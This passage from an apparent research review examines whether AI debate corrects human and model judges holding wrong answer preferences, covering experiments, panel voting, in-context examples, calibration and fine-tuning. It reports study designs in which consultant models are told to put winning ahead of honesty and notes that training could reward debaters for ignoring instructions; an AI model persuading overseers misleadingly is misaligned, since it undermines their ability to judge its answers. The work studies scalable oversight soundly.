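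Swapping the order of arguments also takes fewer debates when the debaters take turns simultaneously. Neither debater has seen the other's current turn, so the experimenter can show the judge the same arguments in both orders, which takes 200 debates and 400 verdicts. With alternating turns, the second debater replies to the first, so the second speech would make little sense if the judge read it first. The experimenter would have to run another 200 debates, and a verdict might then change because of the new arguments rather than the order. Khan and colleagues swapped the order of existing debates, while Kenton and colleagues generated new ones.

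Kenton and colleagues consider it enough to randomise the order and judge each debate once, since this gives the same expected accuracy with slightly more variance. That is enough to estimate average accuracy, but the experimenter here needs both orders to find out which questions the debate corrected. Suppose the judge is right in both orders on 130 questions, wrong in both on 40, and changes its verdict with the order on 30. Its accuracy over both orders is 72.5%, and a random order would give about the same figure. But only judging both orders identifies the 30 questions on which the order decided the verdict, and the experimenter should not count those as corrections. The experimenter should compare the 40 questions the judge got wrong both times with its blind verdicts. If it picked the same wrong answer before reading anything, its preference may have survived the debate.

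## Testing whether debate corrects a judge who prefers the wrong answer

An experimenter needs many judges who start out wrong to test whether debate can correct them. Current models answer most factual questions correctly, and people who are guessing have no preference to correct. Carro and colleagues addressed both problems in 2026 by building their hundred questions around ten false beliefs.

### Ten false beliefs

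The questions cover ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion and quantum computers, with ten questions on each. For each technology, the researchers wrote one true and one false general statement. The false statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has built a plane that flies reliably at or above the speed of sound. Anyone who believes it has reason to choose exploratory research as the answer to the question about United States policy. One false belief can create a preference for the wrong answer on all ten questions about a technology.

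The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had to argue from the same general statements and could not concede. This rule stopped them from drifting toward a shared position and meant that every debate included a defence of the judge's general belief, whether true or false. In the opening round of one debate, which the debaters wrote without seeing each other's arguments, one pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, while the other argued that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

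The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person read one debate or took part in one consultancy. Participants first chose between the two general statements, and the researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges held the false belief. Only 67% of first answers to the specific question agreed with the judge's general belief.

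Models already know most of these facts, so the researchers wrote a true or false belief into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. They also tested models without a supplied belief. In total, the model judges made more than 75,000 decisions.

### Human judges

Ninety-two people answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead, and their accuracy did not improve.

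| Format | General belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

People with a false belief gained 24 points from debate but still did worse than guessing afterward. People with a true belief gained only 9 points, but they had fewer wrong answers to correct. People with a false belief corrected 13 of their 36 wrong first answers (36%), and people with a true belief corrected 6 of 18 (33%). A false general belief made a wrong first answer more likely, but in this small sample it did not make that answer noticeably harder to correct.

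Some participants would have changed their answers without reading anything, and the experiment had no control group that simply answered twice. But random changes are unlikely to explain the result. Participants abandoned 4 of their 38 right answers. At that rate, they would have corrected about 6 of their 54 wrong answers, but they corrected 19.

The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. Two other groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 in the other. Neither change was significant after correction. Across all three groups, debate raised accuracy from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points.

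Consultancy changed more minds, with 16 people correcting a wrong answer and 18 abandoning a right one. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debate. A consultant can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate. Confidence was more informative after debate. In two of the debate groups, answers given with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% of all answers.

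Carro and colleagues also tested whether debate changes the belief behind an answer. Eighty-nine people read a debate on one question and then answered another about the same technology. For example, those who read the debate on aviation policy might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the questions asked before the debate. This is consistent with the correction carrying over, but the 95% confidence interval (49% to 67%) includes chance.

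The researchers chose unfamiliar topics, and people's confidence in their first answers averaged only 58. The experiment therefore shows that debate can correct weakly held preferences in people.

### Opposite movements behind a flat average

As a judge with a belief in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 52.3% of the time before the debate and 50.8% after. This small drop is the net result of two opposing changes. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

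| Belief in the prompt | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 12 of 17 | 8 of 181 |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 13 of 172 | 23 of 26 |

When its prompt contained a false belief, Sonnet still gave the right answer 26 times before the debate, but changed 23 of those answers afterwards. It may not have detected at first that these answers contradicted the belief. The debater for the wrong answer argued from that belief, which made the contradiction explicit. With a true belief, the same process would help Sonnet correct its mistakes.

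Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but other experiments also found that judges with a true belief became more accurate after the debate and judges with a false belief became less accurate. When Sonnet answered a different question after the debate, its accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with a true belief and fell from 14.6% to 5.6% with a false one. In seven further experiments with panels, judges read the debate alone before voting or discussing it. In all seven, accuracy rose by 4.0 to 7.9 percentage points among judges with a true belief and fell by 1.7 to 12.6 points among those with a false belief.

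Consultancy had the opposite effect. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it held a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it held a false one. Both changes brought its accuracy closer to 50%, which is what a judge would score by believing every consultant, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that consultancy corrects a mistaken judge better than debate does.

### Other model judges

The other proprietary models did not all behave like Sonnet. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after debate.

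| Judge | No belief supplied | True belief supplied | False belief supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern as Sonnet, but more strongly, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved whether their belief was true or false. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most when its belief was false, but it still chose the wrong answer four times out of five.

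When the judges were not given a belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = 0.044), correcting 13 wrong answers and abandoning 2 right ones. Sonnet got worse, though the decline was not quite significant (p = 0.068). These judges began with few mistakes to correct. They may also have been too close in ability to the debaters to benefit, since Elasky and colleagues found gains only where the critic could assess answers better than the judge.

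Three small open models did worse after debate even without a supplied belief. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, Llama-3.1-8B from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, though only Gemma's fall was significant. Much of the loss came from position bias. Gemma was right in 67.7% of debates when the argument for the correct answer came first, but in only 27.3% when it came second, so it chose the first answer about 70% of the time whether or not that answer was correct. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 42.4% when the correct side moved from first to second. Sonnet showed no significant effect of order. Gemma's result is therefore evidence that a weak judge can become less accurate after reading a debate, but it provides little evidence about whether debate corrects an answer preference.

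### A belief or an instruction

A model with a false belief in its prompt may just be following instructions. The system prompt told the judge to answer authentically from the assigned perspective throughout. The prompt for the final verdict told it to use only its prior belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The judge may therefore have kept its wrong answer because the system prompt told it to stay in its perspective, or switched because the verdict prompt allowed it to. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have found these instructions contradictory.

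Judges without a supplied belief also gave some wrong answers, which were the models' own mistakes. If a supplied belief acted like a model's own mistake, debate should correct both about equally often. As a rough check, the next table gives the number of wrong first answers that each judge corrected, again calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Its own wrong answers | Wrong answers with a false belief supplied |
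|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 13 of 172 (8%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 6 of 165 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 42 of 163 (26%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 40 of 191 (21%) |
| Total | 42 of 115 (37%) | 113 of 877 (13%) |

Overall, the model judges corrected their own mistakes almost three times as often as they corrected supplied wrong beliefs, and at about the same rate as the 92 human judges (35%). Each question appears twice, once with the arguments in each order, so there are fewer independent cases than the counts include. Some of the models' own mistakes may also have been near-guesses, which are easier to correct than firm beliefs. Even so, the low correction rates for supplied beliefs are a poor guide to how often debate corrects a model's own mistakes.

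A judge given a false belief in its prompt could also be easier to correct than one that is actually mistaken. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time without a supplied belief and 6% of the time with a false one, but the prompt changed its answers without removing its knowledge. When a debater mentions Concorde, such a judge can recognise the fact as true, whereas a judge that never learned about Concorde has to decide whether to trust the debater.

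The judges' confidence also depended on the belief supplied in the prompt. In the panel experiments, model judges were about 10 points more confident in answers that agreed with that belief, but only 3.5 points more confident in correct answers. When the belief was false, they were therefore less confident when they were right. Keeping only confident verdicts would have helped with human judges, but with a model judge it would select more of its errors.

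The researchers tried to give the three open models beliefs without stating them in the prompt. They compared a model's internal activity when it played a character, such as someone with a fear of flying, with its activity when it answered normally. The difference gave them a direction for the character, and they kept the model's activity along that direction from falling below a set level. This worked poorly. Only 58% of the models' first answers matched the intended belief, compared with 76% when the prompt stated it, and Llama and Qwen mostly kept answering correctly when the intended belief was wrong.

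To study a judge's own preference, an experimenter can instead use questions that the judge gets wrong without any such prompt. If the judge is right 90% of the time, finding 100 of these questions requires testing it on about 1,000.

### Stronger beliefs about COVID-19

People often hold much firmer beliefs about public controversies than about supersonic aviation policy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, citing sources, and the judge could question them in each of three rounds.

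Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% in the mainstream group but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate's advantage is therefore larger in the mainstream group because consultancy made those judges less accurate.

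The sceptics began only two points behind the mainstream group, so their general views hardly predicted which claims they would get wrong. For example, a supporter of masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Comparing the two groups therefore does not show whether debate corrects people who prefer the wrong answer. The results by confidence are more informative because they separate correct first answers from wrong ones.

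| Confidence in first answer | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy | Right answers abandoned, debate | Right answers abandoned, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| 40–70 | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| 70–100 | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Debate corrected half or more of the wrong answers that people held with low or moderate confidence, but only a third of those they held strongly. It did not correct significantly more wrong answers than consultancy at any confidence level. Its advantage was that people kept more of their right answers, presumably because an opponent could rebut misleading arguments.

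Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o personas that combined the human judges' views on COVID-19 with their age, politics and other traits. After debate, GPT-4o with a persona was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they did not. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, close to the human judges' 70.1%. These accuracies were measured after debate, so they do not show how many mistakes the debate corrected.

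The personas also did not make GPT-4o judge more like the people it was imitating. Its verdicts after debate matched theirs 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without. So a persona can improve a model's accuracy without reproducing a person's preferences. The researchers also tested model judges on claims about climate change, but the human results cover only COVID-19.

Several design differences could explain why model judges did better here than in the 2026 study. The personas described views on vaccines and masks, whereas Carro and colleagues gave the judge a false statement that pointed directly to the wrong answer. The COVID-19 debaters also had scientific sources to cite. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it supplies information the judge lacks than when the judge must revise an existing belief. Their judges mostly knew the relevant facts already but were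 instructed to set that knowledge aside.

Access to information may not be enough to correct judges if they have to look for it themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed participants GPT-4's answers to two-answer questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then let them do research online. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but these questions did not make them more accurate overall.

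That experiment did not include a multi-turn debate in which an opponent presents evidence against the answer. An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues came closer to this. People who could chat with GPT-3.5 answered 69% of hard questions correctly, and those who also read one argument for each answer scored 73%. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting the model's answers.

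### Votes and discussions among judges

If judges have different preferences, a panel might cancel some of them out. Carro and colleagues tested this with human judges by sorting their existing verdicts into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% after. The gain was significant with both methods.

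Part of the larger gain comes from majority voting itself. If each of three independent judges is right with probability q, the majority is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is higher than q when q is above one half and lower when it is below. People in the three debate groups were right 58.6% of the time after the debate. The formula then gives 62.8%, almost exactly the observed accuracy of the majority. In groups where most members held a false belief, the majority's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 41.7%, so it was still wrong more often than right after the debate.

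Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, and individual accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In other sessions, one person discussed the question with two models, each arguing for a different answer. Accuracy in those sessions went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

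The model panels had three or seven members. In some, every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave most members of each panel one belief and the rest the opposite, so that half the panels had a mistaken majority. Three-member panels with a mistaken majority voted correctly 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. Those with a correct majority improved from 88.9% to 95.5%.

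When three copies of Sonnet had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after discussion (p = 0.022). Most of the loss came from panels with a correct majority. The scoring may have contributed, because the researchers counted as wrong the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree. But members also faced strong pressure to conform. When consensus was required, those in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority.

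Mixed panels, which drew on five models from three developers and gave each member a different demographic persona, did better. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), while in panels of seven Sonnets accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Minority members of mixed panels were also more likely than those of identical panels to adopt the correct answer when they were wrong (27.8% vs. 8.6%) and less likely to abandon it when they were right (11.1% vs. 16.5%).

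The experiment cannot show whether the mixture of models or the personas produced this improvement. Some of it may come from judges that did not fully adopt the false belief, since mixed panels began with more correct answers. These panels were right 61.3% of the time before the debate, so debate and discussion together added only three percentage points.

Using different models does not guarantee different mistakes. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) showed 16 small models the reference answer and asked them whether students' solutions were correct. They then tried every panel of three from the five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. If the panel's three members had made mistakes independently, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time.

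The paper gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error:

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, ρ is 0 and three judges have a third of one judge's variance. As ρ approaches 1, the advantage of adding judges disappears. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the best judges share most of their mistakes. Some of these may be faults in the automatic answer key, which would count against every judge at once. Discussion made the panels worse here too. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% after criticising one another's verdicts, while one copy alone scored 87.8%.

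Discussion can also make judges more sensitive to irrelevant features of the answers. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two responses, then revise its verdict over three rounds with a critic. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same when they reversed the order of the responses, lengthened one, told the models that most people preferred one, or asked for reasoning first. DeepSeek-V3 kept its verdict in 82% of order reversals when judging alone, but only 72% after one exchange with a copy of itself, and its consistency did not recover in later rounds. The other pairs of models also became less consistent after the first exchange in all four tests.

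This experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, so the judge may have changed some verdicts simply because the critic objected. None of the four tests measured a preference for an answer's content, although telling the models what most people prefer comes close.

The choice of critic made a large difference to the judge's consistency. When GPT-4o-mini judged alone, reversing the order of the answers left 79% of its verdicts unchanged. That share fell to 65% after three rounds with a copy of itself as critic, but rose to 83% with a critic that Ma and colleagues had modified to remove its position bias. When another model read several independent judgments and wrote the final verdict, consistency stayed close to that of a single judge. An experimenter who wants a panel of models can therefore collect the verdicts separately, and should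 check on a sample that the members make different mistakes before paying for more than one.

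## Reducing the preference with instructions and examples in the prompt

Changing the judge's prompt takes fewer resources than adding more judges. The experimenter can tell the judge how to weigh arguments, or show it several solved debates before the one it must decide. A model that learns from such examples without any change to its weights is doing in-context learning. Each example is called a "shot", so a six-shot prompt contains six examples.

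A judge can learn several things from the same examples in its prompt. If six example debates all end with a verdict in one format, the judge learns to use that format. If the second answer wins five of the six, it may also learn that second answers usually win. If the winner always cites a dated fact, it may learn to look for dated facts. The experimenter hopes that the judge will also rely less on familiar phrases after reading debates in which the familiar-sounding answer loses. Higher accuracy does not show which of these lessons the judge learned.

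### Six examples and step-by-step reasoning

Kenton and colleagues gave their judges either no examples or six, and balanced the position of the correct answer across the six. The examples did not significantly improve accuracy. With six examples, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, failed to answer at all after debates on three of the nine tasks. The researchers suspect that it could not handle the longer prompt.

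Kenton and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked the judge only for a verdict with one that told it to explain its reasoning first. Explaining first either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. They suggest that a weak judge that writes its own reasoning disregards the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own. If so, asking for reasoning first could strengthen an answer preference, because the judge would rely more on its own view of the question.

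Neither test shows whether answer preferences changed. The researchers did not balance examples where the judge favoured the winning answer against examples where it did not. They also reported average accuracy, which stays the same if a judge corrects some wrong answers but changes as many right answers to wrong ones.

Instructions alone have had mixed results. The judge prompts in this study ended with a reminder that the order of the answers was random and should not influence the verdict. Judges often showed position bias anyway, more in debate than in the other formats. The reminder may still have reduced the bias, but the researchers did not test a prompt without it.

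A small change in wording can also make a model's judgments worse. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, GPT-3.5 agreed with the audience in 82% of debates when asked who had won, but in only 38% when asked who had lost. GPT-4's agreement fell from 84% to 81%.

### How examples create a new bias

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed how much the order of examples can matter. They gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label others. Reordering the examples could raise its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

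The model tended to repeat the most common label in the examples, and also the last label. After three positive reviews and a final negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last example outweighed the majority. On factual questions, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from one of the four examples, although only 24.7% of the correct answers matched one.

Solved debates could affect a judge in the same way. If the last two examples end in a win for the second answer, the judge may favour the second answer in the next debate, which is a position bias. If the more cautious answer wins in most of the examples, the judge may start to favour cautious answers, which would be a new answer preference created by the prompt.

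### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues corrected for such biases by measuring them. They kept the examples but replaced the review to be labelled with "N/A", which gives no reason to prefer either label. With one set of examples, the model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A":

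score(label) = p(label | examples, review) / p(label | examples, "N/A")

A review that the model rates 60% positive then scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. The correction subtracts 0.48 from the log-odds of positive for every review. With four examples, the correction raised the small model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3 improved less, from 93.6% to 94.3%.

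Answer-level calibration works in a similar way, but contextual calibration also captures the effect of the examples. To apply it to a debate judge, the experimenter would keep the solved debates and replace the new question, answers and speeches with "N/A". However, *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that "N/A" can add its own bias when a task compares two texts. The model may treat two "N/A" texts as a match. A debate judge might similarly draw a conclusion from both debaters saying "N/A".

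This correction also misses any preference that depends on the question. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) distinguishes biases caused by a label's name or by the examples from biases caused by words in the question that the model associates with a label. A judge might favour "exploratory research" only when a question mentions government technology policy, and a prompt that replaces the question with "N/A" would not reveal that preference.

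### Examples that contradict what the model learned

Examples can reduce an answer preference only if the judge follows them when they conflict with what it learned in training. Researchers test this by labeling every positive review in the prompt "negative" and every negative review "positive". They score the model's answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the examples perfectly scores near 0%, and one that ignores them keeps its usual score.

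Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test with 16 examples per label in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. The OpenAI model text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with flipped ones, so it mostly followed the examples. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions followed the flipped labels no better than chance. This is a concern for debate because the judges are usually instruction-tuned models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did worse with flipped labels even at the largest number of examples tested.

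Small models from 2024 and 2025 still have this difficulty. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. After eight examples, Llama 3.1 8B labelled film reviews correctly 92.5% of the time if the examples had correct labels and 47.4% if the labels were flipped. The flipped examples disrupted what the model had learned in training but didn't get it to apply the opposite rule reliably. The paper also reports that the models' "override rate" was zero, but this rate counts only predictions that match both the true label and its opposite, so it would be zero for any model.

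Krishna Kumar also found that examples can raise accuracy without teaching the intended rule. When Llama had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, it scored 40.6% without examples, 78.4% with eight correct examples, and 71.6% with eight whose labels were flipped. Most of the gain therefore probably came from something other than the rule in the examples, such as a change in how often the model chose each label.

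Other recent results differ by model and task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a text in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 2 models struggled with flipped labels when given only examples, and did better after fine-tuning. Explicitly telling the fine-tuned models that all the answers were flipped helped further, but the researchers did not try this on models without fine-tuning.

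Adding more examples does not always help. Krishna Kumar reports a 2024 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that smaller models had trouble with flipped labels even after many-shot prompting with hundreds of examples. On 23 reasoning tasks with ordinary labels, the largest Gemma model that Bornschein and colleagues tested averaged 64.6% with 30 examples available and 64.2% with about 150.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a formula for how examples add up. The log-odds that a model behaves as the examples show are

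L = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is its leaning before any examples, N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of the first example and α sets how quickly further examples lose weight. This has the same form as L = b + w, with examples in place of arguments. The researchers fitted a version of it to Llama 3.1 8B as the model learned to answer yes-or-no questions in the character of, for instance, a narcissist. Its predictions closely matched data they had held back (a correlation of 0.98), and a flipped-label task adapted from Agarwal and colleagues gave similar results.

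Suppose a model starts with a 20% probability of showing the behaviour in the examples (b = −1.39), and that γ and α are both 0.5. It reaches 50% after about 8 examples. If b were doubled, it would need about 31. A few examples may therefore offset a weak preference but have little effect on a strong one.

All the examples in that experiment pointed the same way. If a judge's favourite answer lost in every example, the judge might learn to vote against its favourites, which would be no better than always voting for them.

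### A prompt with eight solved debates

None of these studies tested whether examples reduce an answer preference in debate. An experimenter could test this by putting eight solved debates in the judge's prompt, four in which the blind judge's favourite is right and four in which it is wrong. Always choosing the favourite, or always rejecting it, would then give the right answer in only half of the examples. Choosing the better-supported answer would give the right answer in all eight, provided that the correct side argued better in each.

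The experimenter also balances the position of the correct answer.

| | Correct answer first | Correct answer second |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite is right | 2 debates | 2 debates |
| Favourite is wrong | 2 debates | 2 debates |

Each example ends with the verdict and a sentence naming the evidence that decided it. The experimenter shuffles the eight debates for every new question so that the same verdict does not always come last. The experimenter also repeats the test with other sets of eight debates.

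The examples should cover different subjects from the test questions, because arguments about the same subjects could change the judge's views directly. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models answered questions about moral dilemmas and safety, debated them with another model and then answered again. GPT-5 changed its answer 54.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 24.9% of the time. Models often disagree on these questions, so answers to factual questions may be more stable. But if the examples explain that Concorde carried passengers, the judge may get the supersonic question right because of that fact and still prefer "exploratory research" on other questions.

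The test uses 200 new questions, 100 that the blind judge answers correctly without examples in its prompt and 100 that it answers incorrectly. The next table shows what L = b + w predicts if the judge assigns 80% probability to its preferred answer before the debate and the arguments contribute 1.0 toward the correct answer.

| Effect of the examples | Right when the favourite is right | Right when the favourite is wrong | Average |
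|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 40% | 66% |
| Leaning halved | 84% | 58% | 71% |
| Leaning removed | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Leaning reversed | 40% | 92% | 66% |
| Arguments count double | 97% | 65% | 81% |

A judge whose preference has reversed has the same average accuracy as one that learned nothing from the examples, so the experimenter has to compare accuracy on questions where the favourite answer is right with accuracy on questions where it is wrong. Higher accuracy when the favourite is wrong is not enough evidence of a weaker preference, because it also rises when the judge gives more weight to the arguments.

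Converting the percentages to log-odds separates these effects. In the first row, 92% and 40% correspond to log-odds of about 2.4 and −0.4. Half the difference between them is the leaning, 1.4, and half their sum is the weight of the arguments, 1.0. If the examples reverse the leaning, its value becomes negative.

The judge's leaning toward one answer reflects knowledge as well as preference, so removing all of it can lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the answer it favours is usually right. Examples in which that answer is wrong half the time could have this effect by leading the judge to treat its first answers as no better than guesses. The experimenter should therefore also test the prompt on a random sample of questions.

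Two further checks help explain any improvement. The experimenter can show the blind judge the eight examples and then a new question without a debate. If the judge already moves away from the answers it used to prefer, the examples changed its prior answers as well as, or instead of, how it weighs arguments. The experimenter can also remove the explanations from the examples and compare correct verdicts with swapped ones. If the swapped verdicts improve accuracy as much as the correct ones, the judge did not learn from the verdicts, as with Llama's flipped examples.

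### Prompts for the debaters

A debater assigned a side may argue badly for an answer it would not have chosen. Kenton and colleagues prompted debaters to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument before writing their second speech, and to answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. The judge saw the speeches but not the debaters' notes. The researchers also told consultants to put winning ahead of absolute honesty and to consider why it was important not to concede. Such instructions may make a model argue harder for its side, but they cannot give it facts it never learned.

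Including solved debates in the prompt might also help. The experimenter could choose some in which the winning side defends an answer that the debater would have rejected, to give the debater an example of a good case for such an answer.

The prompt can instruct a debater to choose the best-supported answer instead of the one most likely to win. For example, it can tell the debater to write the strongest case for each answer and name a fact that would decide between them before choosing. In the supersonic question, that fact might be whether airlines ever flew passengers at supersonic speed. If the debater recalls that they did, it may drop the phrase it first favoured.

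This request should come in a separate prompt that does not describe the judge. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study often abandoned their prior answer when the prompt described a judge who disagreed with that answer. To see whether the separate prompt works, the experimenter counts the wrong choices it corrects and the right choices it changes to wrong ones.

During training, though, a judge that leans strongly enough toward the wrong answer would reward the debater for ignoring this instruction.

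## Fine-tuning the judge on debates

A prompt has room for only a few solved debates. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learns from hundreds or thousands of them, and each one slightly changes the model's weights.

### One training step

The experimenter picks a question with a known answer, has the debaters argue both sides and shows the judge the transcript. The judge gives each answer a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, so it is largest when the judge is confident in a wrong answer. An algorithm then computes how each of the judge's weights affected the loss and changes each weight slightly to reduce the loss. The process repeats with the next debate.

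Suppose that after the supersonic debate, the judge gives "exploratory research" a probability of 57% and the restricted market 43%. The restricted market is the correct answer, so the loss is −ln 0.43, or 0.84. If the judge had given it 90%, the loss would have been 0.11.

A real update changes a great many weights at once, but the model L = b + w shows the effect on the judge's leaning b toward its favourite answer:

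new b = b − η(p − y)

Here p is the probability the judge gives its favourite after the debate, y is 1 if the favourite is correct and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With a leaning of 1.39 and a step size of 0.1, the supersonic debate lowers the leaning to 1.33. If research had been correct, the leaning would have risen to 1.43. Over many debates, it settles where the average of p equals the share of training questions on which the favourite is correct.

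### Which preferences survive

Two invented training sets each contain 80 questions. In both, the side with the better arguments is correct 75% of the time, and the judge gives those arguments the matching weight of 1.10 in log-odds. The judge starts with a leaning of 1.39 toward the answer it prefers. That answer is correct on half the questions in the first set and 80% in the second.

| Better arguments | Judge's probability for its favourite | Favourite correct, first set | Favourite correct, second set |
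|---|---|---|---|
| For the favourite | 92% | 30 of 40 (75%) | 48 of 52 (92%) |
| Against the favourite | 57% | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

On the first set, the judge gives its favourite too high a probability in both rows. Training lowers the leaning to zero, where the judge's probabilities are 75% and 25%. On the second set, the probabilities already match the results, so training leaves the leaning at 1.39.

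The judge trained on the second set always picks its favourite answer, because even good arguments against it only lower its probability to 57%. This judge is right on 80% of the training questions, whereas a judge that followed the better arguments would be right on 75%. But if the favourite is correct on only half the questions about a new subject, the accuracy of the judge that always picks it falls to 50%, while a judge that follows the better arguments stays at 75%. This could happen if the training questions were about young technologies such as fusion and quantum computers, where "exploratory research" is often the right description, and the new questions were about aviation.

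Position bias is easier to remove, since the experimenter can randomise the order so that position gives no clue to the right answer. *J4R* (2026) describes a judge trained by reinforcement learning to resist this bias. It outperformed GPT-4o by 6.7% on tests of judging, although an overall score does not measure how much of the bias remained. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most of the six fine-tuned judges it tested were more consistent than the models they were trained from.

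In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to read two of their own solutions to a maths problem and decide on a final answer. In one version, one solution gave the model's most common answer and the other gave its second most common. The most common answer is usually more likely to be correct, so if it always came first, the model could learn to choose by position. The researchers shuffled the order to prevent this. However, the most common answer is also the model's prior answer, so a model that recognises it could still learn to keep it without comparing the solutions.

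### Balancing the questions by the prior answer

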